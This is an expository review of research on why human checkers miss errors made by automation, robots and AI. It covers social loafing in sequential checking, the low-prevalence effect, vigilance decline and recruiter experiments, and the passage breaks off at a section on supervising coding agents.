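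Seeing a failure doesn't always make people more careful. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students could let an automated system sort letters from numbers while they kept a marker on target. The share of students using the system did not drop after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the system throughout the failure. The automation shutdown at the end of the 1993 experiment improved monitoring, but it was a total failure that lasted 20 minutes, which is much harder to overlook than a single wrong invoice.

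A single error should not always change how much someone checks. Suppose the clerk has carefully checked 200 entries and found them all correct. If the clerk began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, the expected rate is now 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. If the next entry is wrong, the estimate doubles to about 1%, which is still below the 2.5% break-even point. The clerk would be right to carry on as before if the error were an isolated slip. But if it suggested that something had changed, such as an update to the AI or a new invoice format, the 200 correct entries would no longer be good evidence of the current error rate.

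Tan and colleagues study automation that becomes less reliable without warning, so that people have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors. Someone who has stopped checking sees almost none of those errors. Some checking can therefore be worthwhile even when the errors it catches don't justify the effort on average, because it also shows whether the AI is still as good as it was. *Counting the Bandages* also says that a worker can learn an AI's error rate only by auditing its drafts, and advises erring on the side of distrust.

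*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a similar approach for security analysts. Their AI system would handle some alerts without showing them to anyone, but would regularly send the analysts a sample of alerts to review, partly to avoid the constant reliability that made people inattentive in the 1993 study. The benefit is still a hypothesis. Sampling gives people more chances to see failures, but it doesn't make the AI's reliability vary, so the 1993 result supports it only indirectly. Occasionally handing the whole task back to people has more direct support, because Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that changing who does which task improved monitoring.

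Tracking an AI's reliability does not take many checks. If the AI made errors on 2.5% of invoices and the clerk caught 80% of them, each check of a randomly chosen invoice would have a 2% chance of finding an error. After about 150 checks without finding one, the clerk could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 2.5%. Those checks would cover less than a tenth of a week's invoices, but the clerk would have to repeat them whenever the AI or the invoices changed.

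## Checking work that an AI has already checked

An AI can also be the first of two checkers. In the invoice office, a junior colleague might type the entries, and the AI might mark the ones that look wrong before the clerk checks them all. People used sequential checking long before AI. In hospitals, for example, one nurse calculates a dose and another recalculates it.

People may check less carefully when they know that someone else has already checked. A second check may therefore catch fewer of the errors that got past the first than the formula for combining two checkers predicts, because the formula assumes that each checker works as carefully as they would alone.

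### Why a second checker may ease off

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites experiments on social loafing in which people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in.

The psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed in 1993 that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to lead to something they value. A second checker may have little reason to expect that, because their effort may barely change the result and may not be recognizable as theirs.

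Suppose a careful clerk catches 80% of the errors they see, and a batch contains 100 faulty entries. Without the AI, careful reading prevents 80 wrong payments. If the AI has already caught 95 of the errors, the same careful reading prevents only four. An office that counts only the wrong payments that go out may never learn whether the clerk or the AI stopped the others.

According to Karau and Williams, people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their own contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a coworker performs well and when their work duplicates someone else's. A reviewer who checks work after a good AI has checked it is always duplicating the work of a coworker who performs well, and often nobody can evaluate the reviewer's own contribution.

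Loafing resembles complacency, but it depends on shared responsibility. A person who is solely responsible for a result can become complacent about a reliable tool, but has no partner to leave the work to. Scoring each person separately should therefore reduce loafing, though it may do less to change a belief that the AI rarely makes mistakes.

### When both checkers are people

Many industries rely on two-person checks, and the EU's AI Act requires them for some biometric identifications. There is little evidence for these checks. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues looked for quantitative studies of them outside healthcare and found only nine, most of fair quality. Much of the work on social loafing, where people put in less effort because others share the task, comes from one group of psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin.

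The Berlin group first studied two people watching the same automated system at the same time. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had 46 people run a simulated chemical plant. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner checked the automation less often than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss its failures.

A later paper, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), tested whether a pair still did better overall than one person. In a simulated plant, 36 people ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant, and checked an automated system's diagnoses by opening the underlying readings. Half believed that they shared the checking with the person at the next workstation and that only the pair's combined result would count.

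People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Over the 48-minute session, checking fell slightly among people with a partner and rose slightly among people working alone. Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 different diagnoses on average, not significantly more than one person working alone. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, the pair would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have removed about half of the benefit of a second person. The experiment was too small to show that it removed all of the benefit.

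In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. But when people expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. The feedback came too late to help anyone improve, so expecting it must have been enough, which makes promising individual feedback a possible remedy. Klinger similarly found that a partner helped when the partner could hear the person's misses.

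In an older study of routine error-checking, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), Conte and Jacobs similarly report that having several checkers can make people more or less accountable, depending on the arrangement. They also report that accountability can increase both accuracy and time spent on the task.

Unlike these pairs, the invoice clerk checks after the AI and can see its verdict. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with people who checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. Some checked alone, and others checked first or second in a pair. When second checkers could see the verdicts of a partner who made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less over time, and they missed more of the defects their partner had let through than people working alone did. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs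 alone. Second checkers who could not see their partner's verdicts did not check less, and neither did first checkers, even though they knew someone would check after them.

Seeing how good the partner is may therefore matter more than having one. Two other experiments that Cymek describes support this. In one, people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when a less reliable person had. In the other, people looked for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper part. Telling them that the first inspector was highly experienced did not make them find fewer flaws, probably because they could see that this inspector had caught only 66% of them.

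In 2024, Cymek ran experiments without the competing tasks. People searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. In the first experiment, partners could not see each other's marks, and nobody loafed. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people of the same ability working independently.

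In the second experiment, the second inspector saw the first one's marks. Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. They raised fewer false alarms and found about as many targets, but since they had marks to guide them, finding as many targets doesn't show that they were equally vigilant. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

### A robot that checks first

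Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested a robot as the first checker in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023). They had students search 320 pictures of circuit boards, which contained 96 defects in all, for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each picture appeared blurred, and moving the mouse sharpened a small square of it, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students looked at and for how long. The session lasted about 90 minutes, and the students received no feedback.

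Some students worked in a team with Panda, an industrial robot arm. They watched it move a camera over a tray of boards, and could hear it behind a partition while they worked. Red marks on their pictures showed the defects Panda had supposedly found. The students had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks.

The researchers simulated Panda's inspection by choosing beforehand which defects to mark. They marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session and 19 of the 24 in the last quarter, so the robot appeared to catch 91 of 96 overall.

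The other students saw no marks and were solely responsible for their boards. Panda was also in the room with them, supposedly inspecting a different set. They therefore worked beside an independent coactor, while the team members worked after a first checker. Because both groups had the robot in the room, its presence can't explain a difference between them.

Of the five defects that the robot missed, students working alone found 4.23 on average (85%) and those in the team found 3.30 (66%). Team members' results also varied more, so some may have been as careful as anyone working alone while others missed most of the five.

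Team members did not seem to be trying less. Both groups uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each board and spent about 19 seconds on each one at the start and 11 by the end. Neither the area nor the time differed significantly between groups, though these comparisons covered only the first three-quarters of the session, before the robot had missed anything. Both groups also said they had worked hard, felt responsible for the task and done a very good job.

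### Looking without seeing

If team members searched the boards just as thoroughly, they must have looked at most of the defects they failed to mark. The researchers suggest that team members kept up the routine of moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

In a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed its error but still missed the error. They also didn't know what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots scanned the display that showed what the autopilot was doing but didn't notice that the autopilot's setting was wrong for that stage of the flight.

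A record of the clerk's clicks wouldn't show this kind of lapse, because a clerk who opens every original invoice but hardly takes it in looks the same in the record as one who reads it. Planting errors and checking whether the clerk catches them would show the difference.

Nobody measured mental effort in the circuit-board experiment, so the case for reduced effort rests on ruling out other explanations. The experiment doesn't rule out a stricter criterion for what counts as a defect. A student might have seen a faint scratch, noticed that the robot hadn't marked it and decided that it didn't count. That student would have been paying attention but wanted more evidence than someone working alone. False alarms could help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers report only how many of the five defects people found. The second inspectors in Cymek's mammogram experiment did raise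 fewer false alarms, as you would expect if they had a stricter criterion, but they may also have searched less.

### Loafing, complacency or the marks

The result is also uncertain. After excluding two people, the researchers had data from 42, apparently 22 who worked alone and 20 in the team. They report a p of .029 for the difference in defects found, which fits a one-sided test, where only differences in the predicted direction count. A two-sided test on the same statistic (Z = −1.83) gives about .07. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but the evidence is only moderate. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two of the five defects.

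If the difference is real, loafing is only one possible cause. Team members had watched the robot find every defect in 240 pictures, so they may have become complacent, as they might with any reliable tool. The marks themselves may also have done harm, for instance by drawing people's eyes away from the rest of the board or making a board seem finished. Team members also encountered no unmarked defects until the last quarter, while the students working alone had been finding defects themselves throughout.

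The lack of a difference in felt responsibility is weak evidence against loafing, since people usually loaf when they can share responsibility with a partner. But the students answered only one question about responsibility, and people may not know they are loafing or may not want to admit it.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving four groups the same pictures. One group would work without marks, as a baseline. The other three would see identical marks but receive different instructions. The table shows how each of these three groups should compare with the baseline on the unmarked defects if only one explanation were true.

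| What the researchers tell people about the marks | Loafing | Complacency | Marks or rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable robot made them, and only the team's total counts | Fewer found | Fewer found | Fewer found |
| A reliable robot made them, and each person will get a score for the defects it missed | No difference | Fewer found | Fewer found |
| The researchers marked some defects as examples, and nobody has checked for others | No difference | No difference | Fewer found |

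The baseline group should also expect to be scored, because being scored might make anyone more careful. Even then, the second row would not be conclusive, since a complacent person who expects to be scored may decide to check the robot. Each group would need about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the original experiment, and about 120 for the same chance of detecting a difference half that size.

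### What the person and the robot caught together

Team members found fewer of the defects the robot missed than students working alone did, but the team as a whole caught far more defects. Students working alone found 77 of the 96 defects (about 80%). If team members left all 91 of the robot's correct marks in place, the team found an average of 94.3, including 3.3 that the robot had missed.

| Arrangement | Defects found | Defects missed |
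|---|---|---|
| Person alone | About 77 | About 19 |
| Robot alone | 91 | 5 |
| Robot, then a person as in the experiment | 94.3 | 1.7 |
| Robot, then a person as attentive as someone alone | 95.2 | 0.8 |

Working after the robot made people less vigilant, but a robot and a person together would still have missed less than a tenth as many defects as one person alone. They missed about twice as many as they would have if the person had stayed fully attentive. A factory that assumed its inspector would stay as careful as before would therefore ship about twice as many faulty boards as it expected.

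These totals depend on the robot's accuracy, which the researchers chose. If the first checker catches a share r of the defects and the second catches a share h of what is left, together they catch:

r + (1 − r) × h

With h at 66%, the team catches more defects than a person who catches 85% alone, as long as the robot catches a little over half. People would probably stay more vigilant with a robot that misses so many, so the real threshold may be lower.

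When two people watch a system at the same time, both can ease off and lose the whole advantage of working as a pair. A robot, however, does not check less carefully because a person will check after it. Its correct marks stay unless the person removes them, so a careless second checker can waste most of the benefit of the second check but can't easily make the result worse than the robot's own.

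The second check was slow, however. Students spent about 75 minutes searching. A student working alone found about one defect a minute, while a student teamed with the robot found one that it had missed about every 23 minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a faulty board costs. With finds that rare, an inspector might feel that searching hard was pointless, even if the factory badly wanted those last few defects found.

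The participants were students who knew they were in an experiment, and skilled inspectors might behave differently. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers, expects the problem to be worse at work. She says in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that motivation tends to fall much further in longer shifts with routine tasks and little feedback. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

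### Other kinds of shared work

Studies of other tasks have not consistently found that people loaf when working with an AI or robot. In 2020 Onnasch and Panayotidis had people put cotton balls of certain colours into gift bags, either alone or with a human or robot partner who filled the same collection box. Having a partner did not change how many bags people filled or how many mistakes they made. People with the robot tended to report the least effort. In the circuit-board experiment, performance fell but reported effort did not, so the two experiments do not really support each other. Filling bags also has a visible output, so people who stop working will almost certainly notice, whereas a lapse of attention can be much less obvious.

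In several experiments on teams that included an AI, Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues (*Idle Minds*, 2025) found that the AI's effect on loafing depended on how present it seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (*Generative AI as a Teammate*, 2026) had seven groups of four people brainstorm and evaluate ideas with a chatbot. Some participants left the effort to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas, and the researchers concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing.

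Neither result is strong evidence about checking. In brainstorming, a partner's good idea can prompt another one, so one person's effort makes the next person's more useful. In sequential checking, each error the AI finds leaves the second checker with less to find. Karau and Williams's theory therefore predicts more loafing in checking than in brainstorming, and the mixed results are no reason to doubt that prediction.

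### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people ease off because their partner is good, a worse AI might keep them more alert. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua describes an experiment based on this idea in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The paper starts with a simple model of a recruiter who has to decide whether a candidate is good.

The AI's recommendation leaves the recruiter with some probability p that the candidate is good. The recruiter can accept what the AI suggests, or can study the application. Studying it always reveals the truth but has a cost C, measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. It is worthwhile only when:

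C ≤ p ≤ 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. A recruiter who is 80% sure after seeing the recommendation will study the application and get it right. One who is 95% sure will accept the recommendation and be wrong 5% of the time. Recruiters make no mistakes with a useless AI, because they are unsure about everyone and study every application. They also make none with a perfect AI. With an AI between these extremes, they may accept some wrong recommendations, so improving a poor AI can make the final decisions less accurate.

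Like the clerk who stops checking a more accurate AI, this recruiter is not being careless. The firm loses only if mistakes harm it more than they harm the recruiter. The model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, which makes a poor AI look better than it should. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic but argues that the same tension would remain without the assumption.

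To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. They had to pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability, which he could verify because the applications came from a survey that had tested people's skills. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

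They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then reviewed 32 without it. The table gives the averages for those 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters. It leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

| AI assistance | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
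| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI were right slightly more often than those with the better one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .52). The difference was clearer on a ten-point scale that also included recruiters' confidence in each decision (p = .05 or .06, depending on the analysis). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

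The difference in time is much more convincing. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, while the better AI made almost no difference. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article that still relies on the working paper, says that people with better AI moved faster and delegated more. They were faster than people with the weaker AI, but not significantly faster than people with no AI. The difference is therefore better explained by the weaker AI making recruiters work harder than by the better AI making them less attentive. Recruiters may have needed the extra time because they disagreed with the weaker AI more often, following its recommendations about 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the better AI.

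Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more damaging criticism that recruiters would have done better on this task by intervening less. The better AI was right 85% of the time, so recruiters who had stopped paying attention and accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. The recruiters scored 74% because they overruled more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. Even recruiters whose AI was perfect, and who knew that its recommendations were almost always correct, rejected about 15% of them.

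Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua described the two imperfect AIs differently to recruiters, saying that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to these descriptions instead of the AI's accuracy. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to remain.

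The experiment therefore gives firms little reason to choose a worse AI, but it does suggest that people spend longer on their own judgement when they expect an AI to be wrong fairly often. The recruiters had good reason to expect this, since even the better AI was wrong about one application in seven. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, the robot had missed a defect in only one picture in 64.

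## Rare errors and long sessions

When an AI corrects most errors before a person sees them, the remaining errors are rarer. People miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, even when nobody else checks the work. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Some misses that look like loafing or complacency, perhaps including those in the circuit-board experiment, may therefore come from rarity alone.

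### How much more people miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and his colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In older vigilance experiments, a signal often vanished before an inattentive person could catch it. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people who screen images can keep each one on display as long as they choose.

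Wolfe gave WBUR (2011) an example from baggage screening. If 20 weapons are hidden among 40 bags, people miss about four. If the same 20 are hidden among 1,000 bags, people miss eight or nine.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts do the same at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

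The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the session. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were later found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But the radiologists knew that the later session was a study, and they may have done better partly because they expected to be judged. The researchers also deliberately included many difficult cases, so the 30% figure is not the hospital's usual miss rate.

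By the formulas given earlier, the radiologists' criterion was stricter in the clinic (0.16, compared with −0.28), but their sensitivity was lower (1.37, compared with 1.79). With only 50 cancers, the difference in sensitivity could be chance. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, the criterion was much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity did not reliably change. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average shift is probably smaller.

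In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find more rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that neither of these worked. The only remedy that did was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

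The formula for combining two checkers doesn't apply to people who search together, because they have to agree on an answer. *Collaboration during visual search* (2007) compared pairs who worked together with the pooled answers of two people who worked alone. The collaborating pairs were better at telling whether a target was present but more reluctant to report one, and they found fewer targets. An office that wants the full benefit of two checkers should therefore have them decide separately.

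### What a better AI does to the threshold

As errors become rarer, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should become more reluctant to flag items, and signal detection theory gives the size of this change.

Let p be the prevalence of errors, and let x be the strength of the evidence that an item is faulty, measured in standard deviations above the average sound item. The odds that the item is faulty are:

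p/(1 − p) × exp(d'x − d'²/2)

The first part is the odds before the reviewer looks at the item, and the second is how much the evidence changes them. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the reviewer should flag the item once the odds pass 1. This happens at:

x = d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d'

The first term is the midpoint between the average correct item and the average faulty one. The second is the criterion c, which rises as errors become rarer.

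Suppose the invoice clerk has a d' of 2, and 10% of entries are wrong. The threshold is then 1 + 2.20/2, or 2.10. Faulty entries have an average strength of 2, slightly below the threshold, so the clerk catches 46% of them. If a new AI corrects nine out of ten errors, only 1% of entries are wrong. The threshold rises to 1 + 4.60/2, or 3.30, and the clerk catches only 10% of the remaining errors.

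The table shows the results for 2,000 entries.

| Situation | Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, all mistakes count equally | 2.10 | 92 of 200 | 108 | 32 |
| With the AI, all mistakes count equally | 3.30 | 2 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| With the AI, old threshold kept | 2.10 | 9 of 20 | 11 | 35 |
| With the AI, a miss counts as ten false alarms | 2.15 | 9 of 20 | 11 | 32 |

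The clerk in the second row can recognise a faulty entry as well as before. With the old threshold, the clerk would catch seven more errors but make 34 more needless queries, raising total mistakes from 19 to 46.

The office is still much better off with the AI, since wrong payments fall from 108 to 18. But the AI alone would have left only 20 errors, so the clerk's review of 2,000 entries prevents just two wrong payments.

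### What to ask of a reviewer

A bonus for overall accuracy would make little difference here. A clerk who approved every entry unread would be right 99% of the time, while one who read them all and applied the best threshold would be right about 99.05%.

The office could instead tell the clerk how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is k times worse, the threshold falls by ln(k)/d'. When k is 10, the clerk catches about 44% of errors at 1% prevalence, nearly as many as the 46% caught before the AI arrived. At that ratio, the clerk should flag any entry with at least a 1-in-11 chance of being wrong, not just those more likely wrong than right.

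This doesn't remove the effect of rarity. If the office had treated a miss as equal to ten false alarms all along, the clerk would have caught 85% of errors before the AI arrived and 44% afterwards. To keep the catch rate constant, the office would have to make misses count 11 times as much as before, because the odds against an error have risen from 9:1 to 99:1.

The right catch rate depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a wrong payment costs $50 and a needless query costs $5, the clerk should treat a missed error as ten times as bad as a needless query, and the lower catch rate is the best result the clerk can achieve without getting better at recognising errors. An office that needs a higher catch rate, perhaps because a few errors could be disastrous, has to accept more needless queries.

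Experiments on incentives give some support to this approach. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but that prevalence had more influence than reward when the two conflicted. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people's own motivation also helped.

*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* found that people missed rare threatening targets as readily as other rare ones. In an experiment with dashboard videos of road hazards, people still missed hazards more often when they were rare, even after being briefed beforehand.

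Changing the question may work better than urging people to be careful. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments, each with about 40 adults, who had to pick the item most similar to a target in every image, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect. The invoice clerk might likewise name the most doubtful field in each entry before approving it. The experiments didn't involve checking documents, but the method is appealing because a person who has to choose something every time can't get into the habit of answering "nothing here".

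### Where real reviewers depart from the model

As targets become rarer, people seem to adjust their thresholds much less than they would need to to minimise total mistakes. In the model, a reviewer with a d' of 2 who minimised total mistakes would miss 16% of targets at 50% prevalence and 83% at 2%. In Wolfe's baggage example, people miss about 20% at 50% prevalence and 40 to 45% at 2%. They may care more about misses than false alarms, but a constant extra weight on misses can't explain the gap, because it would also have lowered the miss rate at 50%.

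Reviewers also search less when errors are rare. In the model, a reviewer gets the same amount of evidence from every item, but a person can stop looking early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. A clerk may therefore miss a wrong tax code because they never read that field, and a more lenient threshold would not help.

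Wolfe and Van Wert tested whether people miss rare targets simply because they get into a rhythm of answering "no" too quickly. They put a target in 98% of simulated bags, where such a rhythm should have made people rush their frequent "yes" answers. According to the abstract Schneier reprints in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people did not rush those answers, but they raised more false alarms and became much slower to say "no". Both findings fit the idea that people set their threshold and searching time according to what they expect to find.

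People learn what to expect partly from feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Klinger's buzzers, which did help, sounded only after a miss. The clerk rarely gets feedback on each item, so the laboratory experiments may overstate how much the clerk's criterion would shift.

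Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes start counting milder cases when the real ones become rare. A clerk whose AI has eliminated wrong totals might begin to query unusual abbreviations. The number of queries would then stay steady, which a manager could easily mistake for vigilance.

The model also treats all errors as one category, but people seem to respond to how often each kind appears. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. They found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency (*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the difference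 may come from the items themselves, since the game's designers chose which ones would be rare.

If the same is true of documents, an AI could make a reviewer worse at catching one kind of error without changing the total number of errors. Suppose it removed all the wrong dates but introduced an equal number of invented suppliers. The documents would contain as many errors as before, but the clerk would still be looking for wrong dates.

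People also differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own experiment, with 141 students and a target in 10% of images, five measures together accounted for more than half of the variation in performance. These included visual memory and a 15-minute vigilance test, but how well students searched for common targets predicted performance much better than either. Students who found more rare targets also tended to search for longer.

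### How attention changes over a session

In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) found that the low-prevalence effect also occurs when people continuously monitor moving displays. In long sessions, this effect can combine with the vigilance decrement.

In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, the automation failed once for each person, and people were more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Because they had no earlier failures to learn from, the experiment provides little evidence about a reviewer who finds an error every hour or so.

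A later experiment gave people far more to detect. Sixty drivers, mostly young, spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered itself along a foggy road. They passed a stopped car every two or four seconds and could see each one for about a third of a second. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out dangerously into their lane, and the drivers had to press a button when they saw one that did.

Drivers detected fewer of the dangerous cars after the first ten minutes. They also did worse throughout when cars appeared more often or on an unpredictable side of the road. By the end they were more distressed, and they rated the workload as high. The drop in detection ranged from 6% when the task was least demanding to 20% when it was most demanding. But this difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that heavier demands make attention fade faster.

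Rarity may also explain part of the decline. In a four-minute practice drive with feedback, 10% of the stopped cars were dangerous, about twice the share in the main drive. Drivers may have started the main drive expecting too many dangerous cars and then adjusted. The researchers argue that this adjustment can't explain why sensitivity also fell. But false alarms were often close to zero, so the apparent loss of sensitivity may be a growing reluctance to respond, as in other vigilance experiments.

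Evidence from people doing their real jobs is more encouraging. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts in England read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. The experts worked at their own pace and chose when to rest. The researchers found no significant fall in cancer detection when experts read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more.

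The experts did recall fewer women for further tests as a session went on, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Like people searching for rare targets, they became faster and more reluctant to flag anything, but this mainly reduced false alarms. After a break they recalled more women again, though not as many as at the start of the day.

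This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment with a few dozen students, but it doesn't rule out a modest decline. If the trend is steady, the confidence interval ranges from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer by the 200th case to a slight rise.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real work, with mixed results. The wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but 16 operators in a later study did not. Baggage screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20. In Norway, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 mammograms, and called back about 19% fewer healthy women for more tests.

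The invoice clerk is more like the mammogram readers than the drivers because the clerk also controls the pace. An office that sets a fast pace would lose part of the advantage of that control.

### Whether an AI partner makes attention fade faster

An AI partner could lower vigilance by the same amount throughout a session, or it could make vigilance fall faster. Shorter sessions would help much more in the second case.

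Researchers can't answer this question from the simulated drive because every driver had the same automation. They would need to compare people with and without an AI, both early and late in a session. The table shows invented detection rates for each possibility.

| Arrangement | First half-hour | Last half-hour | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| With an AI that lowers vigilance throughout | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
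| With an AI that also steepens the decline | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

People working with the AI and people working alone should see the same entries, with the same errors in the same places. If the AI group had fewer errors to find, rarity alone could explain a difference between the groups. The people working alone should therefore receive entries that the AI has already corrected, without knowing that anything has checked them. Comparing them with a third group, who work alone on uncorrected entries, would show how much rarity matters.

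The researcher should also decide beforehand how to measure the decline. A fall from 95% to 90% is smaller in percentage points than a fall from 65% to 55%, but larger on the scale that signal detection theory uses. If the two groups start at different levels, which group seems to decline faster can depend on the scale.

The experiments on shared checking provide only limited evidence about how checking changes during a session. In two of them, some people with a partner checked less as the session went on, but students in the circuit-board experiment sped up by about the same amount whether or not the robot had checked first.

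Even a steeper decline might not be a vigilance decrement, because people may check less as they learn that the AI is reliable. A rest near the end of the session could help separate the two explanations. It might restore attention, as it did for Mackworth's watchers, but the clerk would still know that the AI is usually right. If checking recovered after the rest, fatigue or boredom would be the more likely cause.

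The experiment would need many participants because errors are rare. At 20 seconds per invoice and a 1% error rate, each person would see about one error in the first half-hour and one in the last. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10-point fall and a 20-point fall, the researcher would need about 660 people in each group. Adding errors would reduce that number, but the errors would then be less rare, which would change the behaviour the researcher wanted to measure.

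## Why people supervising coding agents miss errors while feeling attentive

Someone supervising a coding agent has a less regular job than the invoice clerk, who checks one small entry after another. They tell the agent what to build, and it reads files, writes code and runs commands until it has something to show. The person may have to approve steps along the way, or may only decide whether to accept the finished code.

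Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI classifier read the sessions and judged that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. People therefore have a lot of work to check that they had little part in producing.

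A supervisor can easily stay busy prompting the agent, approving commands and asking for fixes, yet never check the code and look only at whether the program seems to work.

### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Some had done so on purpose, because the stakes were low or time was short. Others realised they had done so only when something went wrong. One said that finding a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Another said that even a long exchange could be mindless if their side of it was mostly "yes", "no" and "fix this".

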